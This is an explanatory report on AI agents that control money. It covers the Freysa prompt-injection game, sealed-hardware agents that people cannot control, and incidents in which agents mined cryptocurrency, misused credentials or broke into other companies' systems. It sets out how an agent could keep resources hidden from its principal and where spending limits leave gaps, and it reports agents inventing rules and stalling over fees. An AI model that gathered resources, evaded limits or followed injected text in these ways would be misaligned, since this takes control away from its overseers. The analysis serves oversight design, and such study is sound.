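The same month, Ayrey and the project's finance committee accepted a private offer for some of the wallet's holdings of another joke currency, Fartcoin. People, rather than the AI agent, decided to sell and arranged the sale. CryptoRank put the sale at 15 million coins, worth about $22 million at the market price of $1.45, and valued the remaining Fartcoin at $7.4 million. These are paper values, since selling so many coins on the open market would probably have lowered the price.

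Truth Terminal's posts could bring in millions of dollars, but only humans could spend the money. Blockworks describes one case in which someone read the bot's idea for a token, created the token and sent the bot's wallet the share it had asked for. Those tokens were briefly worth more than $7 million, then $4.4 million later the same day.

### Freysa, the guard that gave the money away

Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, featured a language model whose only job was to guard a pool of cryptocurrency. Anyone could pay to send the model a message and try to persuade it to release the pool. Its instructions forbade this whatever anyone told it, but it had a tool that would transfer the whole pool to the player. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, notes that the source code and instructions were public, so players could study exactly how the tool worked.

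The price of a message rose to $444.36 by the end. According to Bitcoinist, 70% of each fee went into the pool, which reached 13.19 ether, or about $47,000. After 195 players had sent 482 messages, one of them succeeded. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* explains that the player convinced Freysa that its "approveTransfer" function was also for accepting incoming money, then offered to donate $100. Freysa approved the donation and sent the player the whole pool.

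Nobody stole Freysa's key, and sealing it in hardware would have made no difference, because the software would have signed the same payment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that blockchains do nothing to prevent *prompt injection*, which means putting text in front of a model that gets it to act against its instructions. The customers who talked the office shop's agent into discounts were doing something similar, but Anthropic and Andon Labs could still cancel an order, while Freysa's payment was final.

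The developers had built the game so that someone could win, and it did not test whether they could have moved the pool themselves. They later ran more games. According to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, Freysa's games, including the first, involved over 1,000 participants and $100,000 in rewards. The foundation's smart-contract wallet later became part of the software behind Freysa. The foundation's co-founder expected agents' wallets to gain spending limits, account recovery and lists of approved destinations, all of which would have made the original game harder to win.

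### An agent in sealed hardware

On 29 October 2024, researchers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a blockchain research group, launched TEE_HEE, an agent with an X account and an Ethereum wallet. They wanted to prove that no human controlled it. The agent ran in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a computer whose memory even the machine's administrator cannot read.

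Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how they handed control of a wallet and an X account to a program. The program generated the wallet's private key inside the sealed environment and never sent it out. The X account took more work because a human had opened it. The program logged in to the account's email address, checked that it had no recovery options and changed the password. Then it did the same on X, removing any phone number, connected app or open session that could have let a human back in.

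Outsiders could check this through *remote attestation*. The hardware produces a certificate with a fingerprint of the program it is running, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, Intel. Anyone could build the program from its published code and compare the fingerprints. If they matched, the machine was running the public program, which had no instruction to reveal the wallet's key.

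The designers kept two ways to regain some control. After seven days, the program would print the X and email passwords so that a human could recover those accounts. The designers could also switch off the single machine it ran on at any time. Neither would have given them the wallet's key, so switching off the machine could have left any ether in the wallet inaccessible to everyone. Nous Research does not report the wallet's balance, and its experiment tested proof of control, not the ability to earn money.

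About 90 minutes after TEE_HEE's launch, a stranger created a token called $TEE. Phala's *Truth of AI Agent* explains that neither the agent nor its creators made it. People had also been confused about who created GOAT.

The seal depends on the hardware being secure. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD environments of this kind. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which an agent's host usually has.

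Other developers have since built agents that run in sealed hardware and try to earn enough to cover their own costs. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, where agents with their own wallets launch tokens to pay for their computing and create successor agents. Not all of these lines have survived.

### Why people build agents they cannot control

A person who sells a new token and also holds the project's funds can sell everything at once and disappear. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who work on decentralised agents and analysed ten recorded talks. They found that distrust of other people was the main motive for giving agents control of funds. One developer said that buyers felt safer when an agent had the keys because no insider could dump the tokens. Others valued the public record of every payment and an agent's ability to carry out a policy at any hour without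 waiting for someone to sign.

Sealed keys also answer the objection that Christiano's reader raised about promises made by an AI that people can always override. A sealed agent that promises to pay a supplier next month can keep the promise even if its creator changes their mind. But it will also pay if the promise was a mistake. Hu and colleagues call this a governance dilemma. A language model can be wrong or be tricked, and the sealed design blocks anyone trying to correct it as well as dishonest people.

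In one Spore.fun attack, people filled an agent's social media feed with posts about a token until the agent treated the token as one it owned. A developer described a partial safeguard in which the server stops running an agent whose token has lost value for two weeks. Other interviewees suggested human counsellors who could veto risky actions, or a group of signers who could freeze an agent. All of these safeguards return control to some people, which users had hoped to avoid.

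It is also unclear who is responsible for what such an agent does. Hu and colleagues list as candidates the original developer, the people whose machines run the agent and the holders of its token, and consider it possible that nobody would be liable. But one developer they interviewed said that although his team had not launched the token linked to its agent, "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does".

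The interviews are good evidence of why people build these agents but weaker evidence that the agents deserve trust, because most of the interviewees make or invest in the technology. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) classifies projects that combine AI and blockchains and finds that agents funding their own operations are among the rarest kinds.

### Can an AI own the money?

Sealing a key in hardware changes who can spend the money but not who legally owns it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) observes that agents cannot own assets or enter binding agreements, and that a human holds the legal identity, bank account or keys behind them. Sealed hardware takes away only the human's control of the keys. If a principal put $10,000 in a sealed wallet and then died, the heirs could inherit the legal claim to the money but be unable to spend it.

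A company can own property, and the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could set one up to follow a program's decisions. That person would form a limited liability company (LLC), a common type of US business, and write an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever the program decides. They would put money into the company and then resign as its only member. The company would still exist and would own the money and any earnings it retained. The program would control those funds, and no human would own a share of the company.

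Many US states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern replied that under some versions of the law, the operating agreement can override this rule. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, called for action against such companies in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He warned that they would be useful to criminals and hard to get rid of, because states compete for registration fees and a company unwelcome in one state could move to another. Critics doubt that a court would accept a company with no members, and Bayern's argument remains largely theoretical. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a person, but Bayern's method does not require this recognition, because the company is the legal person.

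Services that offer to form a company or open an account for an agent can automate the paperwork, but in practice a person still has to sign it. Before issuing a tax number, the US tax authority requires a company to name a human as its responsible party. US banks must identify at least one person who controls a company when it becomes a customer. That person does not automatically owe the company's debts, but the authorities will contact them, and they remain liable for their own wrongdoing.

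A crypto wallet needs none of this paperwork. In February 2026, the exchange Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet". The crypto critic Molly White responded in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* with a mock instruction telling such an agent that its best investment was to send her everything it had.

Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal identity so that people could sue them. The agent might have to carry insurance or post a bond. Because people could blame such an agent for harm they had arranged themselves, Qu and colleagues prefer to allow seizure of its funds while keeping those who deploy it or profit from it liable. But a court order cannot make a sealed program sign a payment, so seizure would work only if the designers had built in a way to do it or the money passed through a company that obeys courts.

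### What the agent still needs

An agent with a wallet still depends on its operator, who can shut down the model or the server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's ability to plan for itself and its ability to keep running when someone wants to stop it, and a wallet provides neither.

TEE_HEE relied on OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to AI models, for all its access to AI models. If OpenRouter had cut it off, the sealed program would still have had the key but no model to decide what to pay for. A developer told Hu and colleagues that most current agents would collapse without their data feeds or model access. An agent can avoid depending on a model company by using a model that anyone may download, as Truth Terminal does, but someone still has to run it. Some networks rent out computers for cryptocurrency without requiring customers to identify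 themselves. Outside those networks, many suppliers accept only cards or bank transfers, so an agent has to find sellers that accept its cryptocurrency.

Qu and colleagues organise these dependencies into levels. At level 1, a human sponsor pays for everything. At level 2, the agent covers its own costs but still runs in one place, so its host can stop it however much money it has. A level 3 agent buys computing from several hosts and starts copies of itself faster than anyone can shut them down. At level 4, it also rewrites its own tools and methods as conditions change. The test for level 2 is

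expected revenue ≥ cost of the model + tools + computing and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

In the vending simulation, GPT-6 Astra gained about $41 a day, which would easily cover its model cost of about $2. The seven agents that Bottleneck Labs tested in the real economy earned nothing in three days, while each ran up about $133 a day in model fees. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, but their source is a LinkedIn post by the agent's creator.

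But an agent with savings can run at a loss for a long time. Qu and colleagues mention a system that costs about $1 an hour to operate. Andreessen's $50,000, placed in a sealed wallet that could pay for such a system, would have kept the agent running for more than five years without any income. At the rate Bottleneck Labs' agents spent money, it would have lasted about a year. A large gift or an uncollected surplus could therefore give an agent years of operation that it had not earned.

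The Hyperdimensional essay *On the Loose* argues that agents beyond anyone's control are inevitable, and its author has met people who say they intend to release some deliberately. But its main example shows that an agent needs more than internet access to be independent. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's approval. The models were still running on OpenAI's computers, where staff could have switched them off.

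## What can an agent keep after the budget is withdrawn?

An agent that loses its budget usually loses nearly everything the budget bought, because the stock, contracts, contacts and records stay in the principal's accounts. To keep anything, the agent would need an asset that survived the withdrawal, a way to use it and somewhere to keep running. The nearest known example from a real shop is Luna's application for a line of credit, but there is little evidence about it.

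### Which part of the system is the agent?

The name "Luna" covers more than one piece of software. Andon Labs' founders said in *Welcome to AI in the AM*, an April 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while customers who picked up the phone reached a weaker voice model. At some of the company's vending machines, each new request starts a separate agent. These agents share some memories, and each has instructions to act as part of a single whole. The founders keep one name because a customer who has heard of Luna would be confused if the agent on the phone introduced itself as Greg.

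"The agent" can mean at least four things, which differ in what they could keep. A *session* is one run of a model, and what it learned is lost unless it wrote it down. A *deployment* is a model together with its notes, instructions, email address and payment accounts. Most people mean the deployment when they say "Luna", and it could keep the most because notes and passwords outlast any session.

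The *model* is a large file of numbers that its supplier runs for many customers at once. The file stays the same while the model runs a shop, and changes only if the supplier trains it further. The *supplier*, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is a company that can own money, and it collects its fees whether or not the shop makes a profit.

| What the money leaves behind | Who normally keeps it | What would show that the agent keeps it |
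|---|---|---|
| Uncollected profit | The principal | The agent can still spend it after the principal closes its access |
| Prepaid services and computing | Whoever can log in to the account | The agent goes on using them after the principal stops paying |
| A credit line | The named borrower, who owes the debt | The lender still advances money at the agent's request |
| Contracts | The company that signed them | The other side still follows the agent's instructions |
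| Suppliers and customers | The shop | They follow the agent to a different business |
| Records and know-how | Whoever holds the files | The agent does better elsewhere because of them |
| Reputation | The owner of the shop's name | People offer the agent money or credit after the shop drops it |
| The principal's dependence | Mostly the model's supplier | The principal restores the agent's access on the agent's terms |

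### Leftover profit and prepaid computing

Profit in the principal's bank account gives an agent more options only while the agent can use the account. If a shop has built up a $3,000 surplus and the principal changes the account password, the agent can no longer use any of it. Only money the agent has already moved beyond the principal's reach, for example to a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the principal doesn't have, becomes retained capital.

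Paying for services in advance is a less obvious way to do this. Suppose an agent uses $600 of the surplus to prepay a company that rents out computers, through an account that only the agent can access. A program that costs $1 an hour could then run for 25 days after the principal cancelled the agent's card.

As with the café's surplus gloves, the shop's accounts would look as healthy as before, because prepaid services count as a current asset. The purchase might also be sensible, since some suppliers give discounts for paying early. To tell whether it was, the principal has to find out who can log in and what is running there. If the program relies on a language model that the principal pays for, cancelling the model account leaves only ordinary software, which can follow fixed instructions but can't plan anything new.

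### Luna's line of credit

A *line of credit* is a lender's agreement to let a borrower draw money up to a limit whenever the borrower likes. On 13 April 2026, Blockchain.News' *Luna AI Runs A Retail Store*, citing the newsletter The Rundown AI, reported that Luna had applied for one without human approval. The report doesn't name the lender or the borrower, give the amount, or say whether the lender agreed. The borrower was probably Andon Labs, because Luna could not legally owe the debt.

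The application shows that Luna had wide discretion, but not that it obtained any credit, let alone kept it. Nor does it show disobedience, since a human manager in the same position might well apply for credit too. The founders told The Cognitive Revolution that they had instructed Luna to stop constantly asking for confirmation, because it was in charge, and that it sometimes asked anyway. Luna similarly told Sherwood News that someone at Andon Labs had criticised it for deferring decisions about prices and stock.

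If a lender did approve such a line, the principal could easily overlook it. Suppose a shop has $5,000 in the bank and an unused credit line of $10,000. The balance sheet shows only the $5,000, because undrawn credit is neither an asset nor a debt, but anyone with access to both accounts can spend $15,000. If the principal cancelled the agent's card and collected the cash but forgot the credit line, the agent could still draw $10,000, and the principal would owe it.

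Applying for credit in the shop's name and recording the application in its files is ordinary business. It would be much more worrying if an agent gave the lender a false name, had the statements sent to an address nobody at the company checks, or left the login out of the shop's records. Blockchain.News mentions none of these.

Some developers now offer credit to agents themselves. *Claw Credit by t54* (sergiochan, 2026) advertises a credit line for agents that want to use online services but lack the cryptocurrency to pay for them. The listing gives the number of downloads as "1+", so it isn't evidence that many agents use such credit. A lender cannot sue a program, so it will probably want a person or company to guarantee the debt, or lend only what it can afford to lose. If the principal guarantees the debt, the agent is borrowing on the principal's credit.

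Weeks after the shop opened, Sherwood News asked Luna whether it should get pay or equity. Luna replied that the current structure made sense because Andon Labs had built both Luna and the shop's infrastructure, and so owned the outcome. It called the wider question philosophical and "probably above my pay grade".

This answer, which a model gave in an interview, is weak evidence of what the system would do if someone offered it a share. It also came through the voice interface, so the model that gave it was probably not the one that applied for credit.

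In April, the founders had described the arrangement differently, telling The Cognitive Revolution that "in its world" Luna had full autonomy over its finances and would have the profits, so the shop was "its own business essentially". They were apparently describing what they had led Luna to expect, since Andon Labs owns the shop. A model given one of these descriptions may answer a question about equity differently from a model given the other. The founders had also considered requiring AI employers to share profits with their workers, but had not adopted the idea.

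### Contracts, contacts and reputation

Contracts often outlast the agent that arranged them, but they bind the company rather than the agent. Fortune reports that Andon Market's two original employees have guaranteed pay and full legal protections from Andon Labs, so switching Luna off would not end their contracts.

The same applies to smaller commitments. Luna told Sherwood News that it had kept reordering bottled water without checking whether the shop needed it, until someone at Andon Labs questioned this and the shop cancelled the recurring order. If Andon Labs had switched Luna off before then, the water would probably have kept arriving at Andon Labs' expense, and Luna couldn't have changed or cancelled the order.

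An agent that is still running has power over a contract only if the other party acts on its messages. A supplier that hasn't heard about the withdrawal might accept one more order by email, but the agent needs a working account to send it. Luna, for example, uses systems that Andon Labs maintains.

On its blog, Luna claims to have built relationships with local artists, arranged consignment deals and started a book club. But an artist who deals with the shop knows an email address, a phone line and the people behind the counter, all of which would stay with the shop if Luna left. Luna's post says that the staff create a warmth Luna can't replicate through a screen, and that Luna can't create accounts on discussion sites such as Hacker News, even with permission. If an artist moved her bowls to another shop because Luna had written to her from there, that would be good evidence that Luna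 had kept the relationship.

Other businesses can also come to depend on an agent. The founders described a simulation in which the model Claude Mythos became a competitor's supplier and then dictated the competitor's prices. Fable 5 had only planned such a scheme. But Mythos had this influence only because it could supply goods bought with its principal's money. Without a budget, it would have had nothing to deliver, and the competitor would have had to find another supplier. If the principal had put a different model in charge of the business, that model would have taken over the influence.

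Reputation works similarly. Andon Market had a rating of 2.6 stars in April, according to The Cognitive Revolution, and Moneywise reported that Luna had "routinely overpromised" and even lied. Customers attach these judgments to the shop and to the name Luna, which Andon Labs can give to another model, as it did with the name Mona in Stockholm.

A reputation is worth something to the agent itself only if people would still give it money or credit when it no longer ran the shop. Strangers sent cryptocurrency to Truth Terminal, but only humans could spend it.

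### Replacing the model behind a shop

Suppose a shop owner switches from one company's model to another's. By its last day, the old model has built up a list of 40 suppliers, six months of sales figures and a page of notes on which artists deliver late. The next morning, the new model logs in to the same email account, reads the same notes and pays with the same card. The suppliers may notice a change in writing style. The old model still runs for other customers, but it can't see the notes or recall any of the suppliers.

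The attendance policy Stan described shows how much of a shop's know-how can be in its files. Luna had written the policy and then forgotten it, so a replacement that had read it that morning would have known it better.

Notes can also pass on the old model's habits. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, asked on The Cognitive Revolution whether people could ever read all the skill files, or written instructions, that trillions of agents might leave for future versions of themselves. If the new model kept buying from a supplier that the notes recommended, the old model would still influence purchases, though it could no longer change the recommendation or check whether it was followed. The owner can end this influence by editing the notes.

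General know-how can also leave the shop through the old model's supplier. If the supplier stores the shop's conversations and trains on them, its next model may be better at haggling or at recognising customers who are fishing for discounts. The supplier could then sell that model to other shops, including competitors, although the original shop's owner paid for the lessons through its losses.

Whether an AI supplier trains its models on a shop's records depends on the contract. AI companies have commonly promised not to train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, while many consumer services allow it by default. To measure how much know-how a model gained from the records, a supplier could train one version with them and one without, then test both in a shop that neither had seen. Outsiders can't run this experiment, and comparing two public models is a poor substitute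 because they differ in many other ways. Knowledge can also reach a model through publications, as when Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper while taking the test.

If a shop depends on one model, the model's provider can withdraw it or raise its price by almost as much as switching would cost. In June 2026, Sherwood News reported that Anthropic had disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. A shop that depended on Fable 5 would have had to stop or find another model at once. The shop's dependence would have given power to Anthropic and the government, and the agent would have stopped along with the model. The agent would benefit from such dependence only if the principal gave in to it, for instance by restoring the agent's card because it refused to hand over the shop's supplier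 list.

### Resources that nobody asked for

Agents can also gather resources without a budget if they have access to something valuable. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case that arose while ROME, an agent for software tasks, was being trained on Alibaba's systems. A firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain network.

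The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured server. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, coinciding with times when the model was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the model had started these actions itself. It had diverted processors from training to mining, and in one case had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have weakened the team's control. The model had not been prompted to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

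Mining cryptocurrency often loses money because the electricity and hardware can cost more than the coins are worth, but a miner who uses someone else's machines doesn't pay those costs. If $100 of computing produces $5 of coins, whoever has the wallet's key gains $5 and the owner of the machines loses $100.

*Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, which suggests that the model mined as a means to some other end. The evidence for that, or for any attempt to build up capital, is weak. The account of the incident omits how much the model mined and who could spend the coins, and it describes no attempt to use them. Models learn from public code, which includes mining software, so ROME may have been trying commands it had seen before. The incident is still good evidence that a model can divert computing power without instructions. The team responded by creating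 tasks with hidden security traps and training the model on examples of safe behaviour.

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures mainly concern access and data. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* lists hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online among the cases the company published in September. These cases involved unreleased models during training and evaluation. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) highlights one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient".

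Four more cases involving financial, medical and government data followed in October. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI rated two new incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. A working password can give an agent access to money or computing, although seeing financial data does not necessarily give it control of money. Cancelling an agent's card does not disable a password that the principal doesn't know the agent has.

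In the earlier incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that an agent also entered a customer's account at Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, but did not breach Modal's core platform. This access could let an agent run programs at the customer's expense, and OpenAI could not end it by cancelling a budget.

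In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that included obtaining money and computing power. The models of the time could rent computers but struggled to pass identity checks. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are best read as a minimum for what current models can do. Even so, the 15 more recent businesses on Pion all lost money.

Andon Labs' founders told The Cognitive Revolution that they would be alarmed if an agent opened a second shop by itself, choosing the site, raising the capital and organising suppliers. Luna told Sherwood News that it saw potential for more Andon Markets in other cities, but first had to make the original work. It would be alarming if Andon Labs discovered a second shop only after it opened, whereas a shop it had approved and paid for would be ordinary growth and would belong to Andon Labs.

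An agent might also keep resources without aiming to. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, expects that some basic AI systems will soon be able to survive on their own, and that selection will then favour those that establish themselves, much as animals fill a niche without long-term plans. Suppose 1,000 abandoned agents each have some prepaid computing left. A year later, the only ones still running will be those that happened to find an income. Even if training doesn't favour self-preservation, as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues, this kind of selection could. But it would require many agents that nobody stops, whereas Andon Labs can stop Luna and Mona at any time.

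### Developers' rules against gathering resources

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, bars them from pursuing goals beyond those their instructions call for. Its examples of forbidden goals include evading shutdown and accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources.

Anthropic's constitution plays a similar role for Claude. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, to refuse power it shouldn't have, and to cooperate with ways of overseeing power and taking it back.

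These rules are hard to apply to a shop because an instruction to make a profit is an instruction to gather resources. Under the Model Spec, applying for credit to buy stock could serve the principal's goal, while renting a server to avoid shutdown would not. Under the constitution, much would depend on whether the principal had authorised the borrowing. Andon Labs had told Luna to act without constantly asking, but whether that covered a line of credit is debatable. The founders complained that the constitution contained very little about how AIs should behave as autonomous beings, and almost nothing about how they should behave as employers.

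The rules also describe the behaviour developers are aiming for, which training doesn't always produce. OpenAI had a rule against accumulating credentials, but some of its unreleased models misused credentials.

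## Do spending limits stop control from building up?

A *spending limit* is a rule, enforced outside the model, on how much an agent may pay, how often, to whom or for what. Limits can stop an agent from accumulating money, and they work even when training has failed to make the model obey. They do less to reduce the total an agent directs over a year, because it can spend a small sum many times.

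### What each kind of limit covers

| Limit | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | The size of any one payment | The number of payments |
| Cap per period | The total spent in a day, week or month | What the agent buys |
| Cap on the balance | The most the agent can lose at one moment | How often the principal refills the account |
| Approved payees | Who receives the money | The price and the quantity |
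| Approval above a threshold | Large payments | Payments just below the threshold |
| Sweep to a fixed float | How much profit the agent can hold | How many times the agent reuses the float |

Most of these gaps are easy to exploit, even by accident. Suppose a café's agent needs a person's approval for any payment over $100 and is buying a $240 coffee grinder. If the seller accepts instalments, the agent can pay $80 three times in one month without anyone reviewing the purchase. A monthly cap of $200 would block the third payment, but the café would already have paid $160 for a grinder it doesn't own.

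Principals therefore usually need several limits at once. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, runs eight checks on every request. They include a maximum payment, permitted hours, a list of approved addresses, a review of first payments and a minimum balance. The eighth check adds the new payment to what the agent has spent over the past day, week and month, and rejects it if any total would exceed its limit.

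How much an agent can spend in a short time also depends on how the limit's period is measured. FluxA, a small company that sells payment software for agents, lets users cap each agent's monthly spending. According to FluxA's *Spend Limit (per agent)*, the count restarts on the first day of each calendar month. An agent with a $1,000 cap could therefore spend $1,000 on 31 January and another $1,000 the next day. A rolling limit like the one in *AESP* would make the agent wait until the first payment was a month old.

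A single broad entry makes a list of approved payees less restrictive. Circle, which issues stablecoins, offers wallets for agents that owners can restrict to approved smart contracts. An owner who wants the agent to exchange one token for another has to approve the exchange contract, which allows many more uses of the money than approving a single supplier would.

### Collecting the profit

A *sweep* regularly transfers any money above a fixed float to the principal. Offices have long controlled petty cash with a related method, the *imprest system*. A cash box starts with, say, $200. The person in charge uses it to pay for stamps and taxis and keeps the receipts, so the cash and receipts always add up to $200. When the cash runs low, the employer checks the receipts and puts back the amount they show. In a shop, sales refill the float, so the principal mainly has to take money out.

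Suppose an agent starts with $500 and earns 20% on it every ten days. If it reinvests everything, it has $600 after the first cycle and $720 after the second. After 36 cycles, about a year, it has

$500 × 1.2³⁶ ≈ $354,000

If the principal instead sweeps the account back to $500 after every cycle, the agent never holds more than $600, and the principal collects 36 × $100 = $3,600. Less frequent sweeps give results in between.

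| Sweep | Most the agent ever holds | Profit over the year | Stock the agent buys over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cycle | $600 | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Every 3 cycles | $864 | $4,368 | $21,840 |
| Every 9 cycles | $2,580 | $8,320 | $41,600 |
| Never | $354,000 | $353,900 | $1.77 million |

These figures assume that the agent earns 20% in every cycle however much it buys, never makes a loss, and pays no rent, tax or model fees. The least realistic assumption is that demand never runs out. In its last cycle, the agent whose account is never swept would have to buy and sell about $295,000 of stock within ten days. If it could sell only $5,000 of stock per cycle, measured at cost, it would reach that ceiling after 13 cycles and finish the year with about $28,000, most of it idle cash.

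Sweeping every cycle prevents compound growth, but the agent still directs $18,000 of purchases a year, as in the earlier float example. If it switched to goods that sell twice as fast, it would buy $36,000 of stock a year with the same $500, despite the sweep. A principal that wants to limit the agent's influence on suppliers and customers also needs to cap purchases. A cap of $1,000 a month would limit them to $12,000 a year, however fast the goods sell.

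The principal loses little from the sweep if the business can't use more money, as with a vending machine. If the business could grow, the principal can still put some of the profit back by raising the float. Unlike leaving the profit in the account, this requires someone to make a decision.

If a sweep counts only cash, an agent with $600 in the bank could easily defeat it by spending the full amount on stock the day before the transfer. The principal should therefore count the float as cash, plus stock at cost, plus customers' payments still on their way. Even this leaves out anything outside the shop's accounts, such as an unrecorded credit line.

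Refilling the float after losses creates a different problem, because the losses add up while the balance keeps returning to the same amount. An agent that loses a tenth of its $500 float every cycle costs the principal $50 each time, or $1,800 a year. Under the imprest system, the employer guards against this by checking the receipts before paying.

Automatic top-ups skip that step. OpenAI offers them to business customers who buy credits for its coding agent, Codex. The customer chooses a minimum and a target balance, and OpenAI charges the saved payment method whenever the balance drops below the minimum. A monthly limit is optional, and leaving it blank allows unlimited purchases. With a minimum of $20 and a target of $100, an agent that used $80 of credit a day would cost about $2,400 a month, although its balance would never exceed $100.

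### Instructions are not limits

People often try to limit an agent's spending by giving it instructions. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* warns that a saved instruction such as "ask me before using credits" does not add an approval step to billing. When the user's included allowance runs out, the software can still spend available credits automatically.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) calls an instruction of this kind soft enforcement. The model sees in its prompt how much of its budget remains, and may or may not stay within it. With hard enforcement, other software counts the agent's actions, time or spending and halts the agent at the limit, so the limit doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Principals can use both, since an agent that knows its budget may plan better. But *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations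 of coding agents never randomly varied the budget or whether the agent knew it, so they can't show how much the knowledge helps.

Agents can also exceed hard limits. Software that checks the budget between actions can't stop an action halfway, so an agent with $2 left can start one that costs $5. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, reduces this problem by capping the length of a model's next response at the number of tokens left in the budget.

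Simultaneous requests can also exceed a limit that would hold if they were made one at a time. If an agent has $100 left and sends two requests for $80 at the same moment, the software may compare both with the same $100 and approve $160. OpenAI tells its customers that a credit balance can go negative when a task finishes after others running at the same time have used up the credit. *AESP* prevents the double approval by reserving the money in the same step as the check, so the second request is checked against the remaining $20.

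Capping each agent's spending also leaves a gap when agents can hand work to other agents. If each agent has a cap of $100 and one of them starts nine helpers, the ten agents can spend $1,000 in total without any of them breaking its limit. *Concordat* deals with this by splitting the budget, so an agent that gives a helper $30 of its $100 has $70 left. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, so an agent that "gave" a helper −$50 would have ended up with $150. The developers fixed this in the next version.

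*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets and tries to rule out such errors before the program runs. It represents a budget as a value that the Rust programming language prevents code from copying. Spending from the budget replaces this value with a new one for the remainder, and a helper returns whatever it did not spend. The method does not restrict code that has permission to create a new budget, so the principal must not give the agent that permission.

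### DX Terminal Pro

A trading event called DX Terminal Pro tested both kinds of control on a large scale. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how 3,505 agents traded with their users' money for 21 days. The agents deployed more than 5,000 ether and made trades worth about $20 million in 12 joke currencies similar to GOAT, the one Truth Terminal promoted. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model, and the software prompted each one 12 to 15 times an hour to buy, sell or do nothing.

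Each user's money sat in a smart contract called a vault. The agent could swap one permitted token for another inside the vault. It could not withdraw money, change the settings or the user's strategy, transfer ownership, or use any other contract. Users could pause the agent, change its instructions, withdraw ether it had not invested, and order an emergency sale, but they could not pick individual trades.

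An agent restricted to swaps can't send the money elsewhere, but it can still lose it. Every swap cost 2.3% in fees. An agent that put its whole balance into a token and sold it again ten times would lose about 37% without breaking any rules, even if prices never moved. Fees on $20 million of trades come to about $460,000. Barton and colleagues compared several groups of active users, and in the most successful group, the 87 people who adjusted the settings and never used the chat, only 41% finished with a profit.

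Users could set a maximum trade size and a maximum *slippage*, the gap between the price an agent expects and the price it gets. Software outside the model enforced these limits by rejecting any proposed trade that broke either one. Users could also adjust five sliders, for preferences such as how often to trade and how much to spend, and write a strategy in plain language, but these controls only shaped the prompt.

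The sliders worked reasonably well during the event. Agents spent about 2% of their available ether at a time on the lowest trade-size setting and about 95% on the highest. The most active setting produced six times as many trades as the least active. But the team had to revise the prompt 24 times to get these results, and tests before launch showed how unreliably a model can follow written preferences.

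In one test population, agents cited rules they had made up, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57% of their decisions to sell. The share fell to 3% after the team removed wording that sounded like law, told the agents that their past decisions were not precedents, and banned invented rules.

Fees made agents too cautious. In 32.5% of the cases where agents chose to do nothing, the fee dominated their reasoning, often before they had considered how far the price might move. That share fell below 10% after the team presented the fee next to typical daily price changes of 10–50%. Moving one sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first raised the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%.

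Numbers in the prompt were especially risky. Some agents read "allocate up to 33%" as a target and kept trading to get back to equal shares, paying fees each time. A maximum enforced by other software can't be misread this way, although an agent may still waste time proposing trades that the software rejects.

Barton and colleagues built and ran the system they studied, and the figures on invented rules and fees come from their own tests before launch. The evidence that prompt changes altered behaviour is fairly strong, because the team replayed the same market situations with different prompts. The evidence about restraint is weaker, because no agent had the power to withdraw money and the event can't show what the agents would have done with that power.

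Limits on individual agents do not stop many agents from buying the same asset at once. On the third day of the event, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. The agents did not communicate, but they ran on the same model and received the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. A company that ran 50 trading agents with $500 each could end up with $25,000 in one token without any agent exceeding its cap. To prevent this, it would need a limit on their combined holdings.

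### Limits in current products

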